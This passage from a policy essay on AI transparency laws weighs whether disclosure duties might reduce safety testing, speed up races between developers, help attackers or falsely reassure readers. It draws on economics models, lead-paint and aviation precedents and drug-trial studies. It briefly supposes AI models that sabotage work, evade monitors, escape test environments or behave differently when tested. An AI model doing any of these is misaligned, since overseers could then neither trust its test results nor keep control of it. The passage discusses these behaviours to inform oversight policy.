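The worst outcome would be for Congress to pass the bill and a court to then strike down the federal transparency duties on free speech grounds. The bill doesn't tie its ban on state laws to those duties, so the ban might survive, and developers would then have no transparency duty at either the state or federal level. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that ends the ban in any area where a court blocks the federal rule.

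## Could a duty to disclose make things worse?

A disclosure law could do harm even if it survives in court and companies file honest reports. A company might stop looking for problems that it would have to report, or skip safety work after learning how close its rivals are. A published report could help attackers, or make readers feel safer than they are. The concerns about less testing and helping attackers both apply well to frontier AI, although nobody has shown that the new laws have caused either. The argument that disclosure would lead rivals to skip safety work is mostly theoretical, and there are also theoretical reasons to expect the opposite. The evidence on false reassurance comes from experiments with coins and water pipes, not AI.

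### Less testing

A company can't report a danger it hasn't found, so a duty to report findings may discourage it from looking. Economists disagree about how much this matters. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) studied sellers who can pay to learn more about what they sell. If the law lets them keep quiet, they investigate too much, because they can raise the price after good news and hide bad news. A duty to disclose reduces investigation in this model, but only the wasteful part. Shavell concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable.

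That result assumes the buyer and seller know equally little at the start. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a homeowner who already suspects that underground water is damaging the foundations. If she must show buyers any surveyor's report, she has a reason not to hire a surveyor, because without a report her house looks like any other unsurveyed house. A duty to disclose therefore discourages investigation most where the owner suspects bad news. Mandatory disclosure was still the better rule in their basic model, but voluntary disclosure could do better once they added complications, such as survey costs that differ between owners.

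Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a stronger case against compulsion. In their model, firms can pay to learn how much harm their products will do. Customers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never ran a test, so silence hurts a firm less than the unravelling argument predicts. Testing then carries fairly little risk, since the firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. A duty to disclose stops firms from withholding bad results, so fewer of them test. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall.

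But in that model, the extra tests help society only by producing more favorable results, because firms still hide unfavorable ones and can't make the product safer after a test. The main reason to test a frontier AI model is to find dangers and fix them, so we need a different example for AI.

Suppose a test costs a developer $2 million and has a 0.2 chance of finding a danger. Fixing the danger costs $5 million and saves the developer a loss of $20 million, a net gain of $15 million. In millions of dollars, the test is worth:

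0.2 × 15 − 2 = 1

Now suppose that the developer must disclose any danger it finds, and that the publicity, lawsuits and lost contracts cost it another $8 million. The net gain from finding the danger falls to $7 million, and the test is worth:

0.2 × 7 − 2 = −0.6

The developer stops testing. The danger stays in the model, and the law produces no report.

The incentive to test is weaker if other people would bear part of the loss. Suppose the developer would lose only $10 million of the $20 million and puts the chance of finding a danger at 0.6. Without a duty to disclose, the test is worth 0.6 × 5 − 2 = $1 million, so the developer runs it. With the duty, each danger it finds leaves it $3 million worse off, so the test is worth 0.6 × (−3) − 2 = −$3.8 million, and a higher chance of finding a danger would lower that value further. If the risk is catastrophic, other people would bear nearly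 all of the loss, so many developers would have little financial reason to test even without a disclosure law.

### What happened with lead paint

American rules require owners to disclose lead paint but not to test for it. Since 1996, sellers and landlords of most homes built before 1978 have had to tell buyers and tenants about any lead paint. HUD's *The Lead Disclosure Rule* describes this as a duty to disclose "known information", so an owner who has never tested has little to disclose. *Research to Move Toward Evidence-Based Recommendations for Lead Service Line Disclosure Policies* (Lu, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, 2019) reports that very few homes have been inspected for lead paint. An inspection costs $600 to $1,000 and can reveal a need for repairs costing tens of thousands of dollars.

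The lead paint disclosure rule shows that a duty to disclose may fail to produce information, but not that the duty made owners test less. Certified inspectors are scarce, and most owners probably had no plans to test before 1996 either.

California's AI law has a similar gap, because a developer that never assesses the risk from internal use has nothing to summarise for the state. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to skip a risk assessment, or do it less rigorously, if a reporting duty depends on it and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

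Developers have reasons to test even if they must disclose the results. They must follow their own safety frameworks, which describe how they assess risk, and a test of a model's hacking ability also measures its programming skill. They would be more tempted to skip tests of whether a model can sabotage work or evade monitors, which reveal nothing a customer would pay for. No developer is publicly known to have cut its tests because of a reporting law, but outsiders would have difficulty noticing if one had.

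### A duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, because firms could no longer respond to that requirement by testing less. In the first example, an expected penalty of more than $600,000 for skipping the test would make the developer run it.

Regulators usually know too little to specify the right test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. An AI developer could likewise satisfy a vague duty with a single easy test.

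Rochester, New York, dealt with this problem by doing the tests itself. Since 2006, city inspectors have checked older rental homes for damaged paint, and landlords must fix any hazard before they can get a certificate of occupancy. *Rochester's Lead Law* (Korfmacher, Ayoob and Morley, 2011) reports that inspectors made 58,177 interior checks in four years and covered nearly all of the target homes. About 94% passed, far more than local campaigners had expected, perhaps because landlords had made repairs before the visit.

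The choice of test mattered even here. In high-risk areas, the city also tested the dust in homes that had passed the visual check, and found hazardous levels of lead in more than 1,900 of them. The new inspectors, administration and laboratory work cost about $600,000 a year, close to what California's governor proposed to spend on carrying out SB 53 at the state's emergency office. Unlike Rochester's inspectors, who had a standard way to measure lead, AI officials have no standard way to measure most catastrophic risks.

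### Protection for those who report

Another remedy is to make disclosure less costly. The developer in the first example would choose to test if disclosure cost less than $5 million. If legal protection cut that cost from $8 million to $4 million, the test would be worth 0.2 × $11 million − $2 million = $0.2 million, just enough to justify running it.

American aviation has offered such protection since 1975. A pilot or mechanic who makes a mistake can report it to the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), someone who reports within ten days escapes a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. NASA now generally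 receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to its *CALLBACK*. This shows that people are willing to use the system, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the system has prevented.

Companies have a separate scheme with stricter conditions. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) requires an airline to report an apparent violation within 24 hours of detecting it, and normally before the FAA learns of it some other way. The airline must stop the violation immediately, agree on a lasting fix and later check that the fix worked. If it does all this, the FAA takes no action against it and keeps the records from the public. Reckless and deliberate violations don't qualify, and the FAA can use a rejected report as evidence.

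The rule for airlines would suit AI developers fairly well. A company whose model escaped from a test environment would have one day to report the escape and would lose the protection if it waited for the victim to complain. Requiring a lasting fix would also get the state more than California's short incident report does.

However, the FAA mainly protects companies from its own penalties, which can be serious for an airline. California's maximum fine is so small that waiving it would mean little to a large developer. The $8 million in the example came from publicity, lawsuits and lost contracts, so protection for AI developers would have to include secrecy or limits on lawsuits. Secrecy would remove the public pressure that seems to have made pollution disclosure work, and limits on lawsuits would hurt victims. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports.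 NASA can hide one pilot among many, but readers could often guess which of five developers had reported an unusual break-in.

This protection makes the most sense for near misses, which outsiders would otherwise never hear about. Legislators could exclude incidents that harm someone outside the company, much as the aviation scheme for individuals excludes accidents.

### Racing

Disclosure could also make developers hurry. If a filing shows that a competitor will finish training in June, a company might drop a month of safety tests to release its own model in May. Belfield acknowledges that companies could worry about this if training dates were public.

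*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) contains the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI avoids a disaster that would ruin everyone.

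Take two teams that know each other's skill and care only about winning. The leader's skill is 0.3 higher. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could match its speed by choosing 0.5, and it would rather take that gamble than lose. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the other team could catch up only by dropping to zero. This happens at 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. More generally, the leader's safety level is:

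s = gap in skill ÷ enmity

with a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a team minds another team's safe success, from 0 if it would be just as happy as with its own to 1 if it gets nothing from it. If enmity were 0.5 in this example, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

The three researchers concluded that more information tends to make the race more dangerous. Their safest case is one in which no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. But real developers already know a good deal about their own abilities, so what matters for a disclosure law is the effect of learning about the others. Working through the equations for two teams, with skills spread evenly over a range, shows that this effect can go either way:

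| Range of skills | Enmity | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own skill | Chance of disaster if both skills are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 33% | 42% |

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later studied a race in which the faster team is more likely, but not certain, to win. They found that publishing the teams' abilities lets them be more careful if they learn they are far apart, but leads them to take more risks if they learn they are close. Races were usually more dangerous when a small lead made victory much more likely.

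Both models assume that safety always slows a team down and that coming first matters a great deal. If safer AI systems also sold better, or second place were nearly as profitable as first, developers would have less reason to neglect safety. The leading developers also release systems often, and outsiders test them on the same benchmarks, so each developer already knows roughly how close its rivals are. An ordinary transparency report would add little to that knowledge, though advance notice of a very large training run could add more.

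Evidence from drug companies suggests that firms don't always speed up when they learn more about their rivals. In 2017 the American government strengthened the duty to report clinical trial results. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, looked at mid-stage trials, which give the first real indication of whether a drug works. The share of these trials with results reported within two years rose from 68% to 78%, mostly because companies reported more failures.

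The companies then slowed down. The median mid-stage trial took about 900 days instead of 700, and companies waited longer after an early trial before starting the next one. Much of this evidence simply compares trials before and after the rule changed, so something else may have slowed them. The evidence that companies were waiting to learn from each other is better. Only after the rule changed were they less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported.

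Wang, however, found that companies started more trials after a broader reporting duty revealed more failures. Most of the extra trials were on existing drugs, which suggests that companies were quickly following others' work. AI developers might similarly wait to see whether a rival's expensive run succeeds, or rush to copy it if it does. Neither study measured whether companies became less careful, which is the main fear with AI.

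The effect also depends on what developers disclose. The race models concern the disclosure of skill, but a law could require developers to disclose their safety work instead. Kolt and colleagues argue that a duty to report the results of safety tests could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. If a company knew that its main competitor was spending eight weeks on tests, it would have less to fear from doing the same. This works only if the company believes its competitor, which is one more reason for audits. Kolt and colleagues would send details of current and planned runs only to governments, but share test results and safeguards with other developers and outside experts as well. Restricting the details of runs is a sensible precaution, although the danger is still conjecture.

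### Dangerous details

The clearest precedent for withdrawing published information comes from chemical plants. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to plan for accidents. About 15,000 of them filed plans in 1999. Each plan estimated how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in the worst case and how many people lived within that distance.

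The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put the scenarios online, but the FBI and other security officials objected that a searchable national database would help terrorists choose a target. In August 1999 Congress blocked general release for a year while the government weighed the risks. The government then opened reading rooms where a visitor could see paper copies for up to ten plants a month and take notes, but not photocopy them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency also took the less sensitive parts of the plans off its website.

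Under the restrictions, a resident could still find out about a nearby plant. But researchers and journalists could no longer easily compare thousands of plants, and a plant manager couldn't easily see whether similar plants had smaller danger zones. Comparisons like these seem to have helped cut greenhouse gas emissions. Nobody knows whether the restrictions prevented an attack.

Disclosing too much about an AI model could help attackers. If a developer published the exact instructions that made its model help with a biological weapon, criminals could copy them. A report on weak security could show a spy where to break in. A developer can often avoid this by publishing the result of a test and keeping the method secret. Belfield suggests that a company tell the public whether its security meets its commitments, and tell the government exactly what protection it has.

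Some details aren't worth keeping secret. Belfield expects the locations of the largest runs to become increasingly obvious, because few other uses justify a data centre that draws a gigawatt, and its power supply is often visible in satellite images. It is harder to decide whether other details should be shared. Kolt and colleagues point out that a new way to control a model's behaviour is both a safeguard, which other developers should learn about, and a capability, which they may use to compete.

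Confidential filing keeps these details from most attackers, but also from most of the people who might act on them. And because it puts many companies' secrets in one place, a hacker who got into a state's portal might find every large developer's account of its own weaknesses.

Secrecy would do less harm if it had a time limit. People who find a flaw in software often tell the maker first and publish the details once it has had time to fix the flaw. An AI law could similarly keep a report confidential for, say, 90 days, and let the developer ask for more time if publication would still be dangerous. Some details, such as a method for making a pathogen more infectious, should stay secret indefinitely. But a developer can usually fix a gap in its monitoring, and after that there is much less reason to hide that the gap existed.

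### False reassurance

People may trust a company more for being open with them, even if what it disclosed should worry them. The best-known experiment on this is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Some participants saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, then guessed how much money was in them, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had a better look at the jars suggested values to them. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were accurate, and others if the guesses were high.

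Advisers with an incentive to exaggerate suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their guesses rose by more than a dollar on average and were less accurate. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made the advisers feel morally freer to exaggerate, and that some exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount their advice.

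The comparison with AI developers is loose. The advisers were strangers playing for small sums and had no reputation to protect, while a developer publishes many reports that readers can compare. The public also already knows that developers profit from the models they test, so formally disclosing that conflict would change little.

An online experiment by Lu and colleagues is closer to what a transparency report does. They asked people to imagine renting a home whose landlord had disclosed a lead water pipe. When the landlord added a test result below the government's "action level", people thought the risk was lower and were less willing to act on it. But the government uses that level to judge how well a water company controls corrosion across its whole system, not as a health standard. A single test can also miss a temporary peak in lead.

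A report that a model is below its developer's threshold for "high" risk could mislead readers in the same way. The developer chose the threshold, and the test may have missed the danger. Readers also tend to assume that if a test found no danger, there is none. This effect hasn't been shown for AI reports, but it is more plausible than the one in the coin experiment because it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

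Lawmakers could require developers to state how large a danger each test might have missed. If a model sabotages none of 200 test tasks, for example, its true rate of sabotage could still be as high as 1.5%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing:

0.985^200 ≈ 5%

Across a million real tasks, that rate would mean 15,000 acts of sabotage, and even that estimate holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A legislator who saw that figure beside the clean result would be less likely to conclude that the model was safe.
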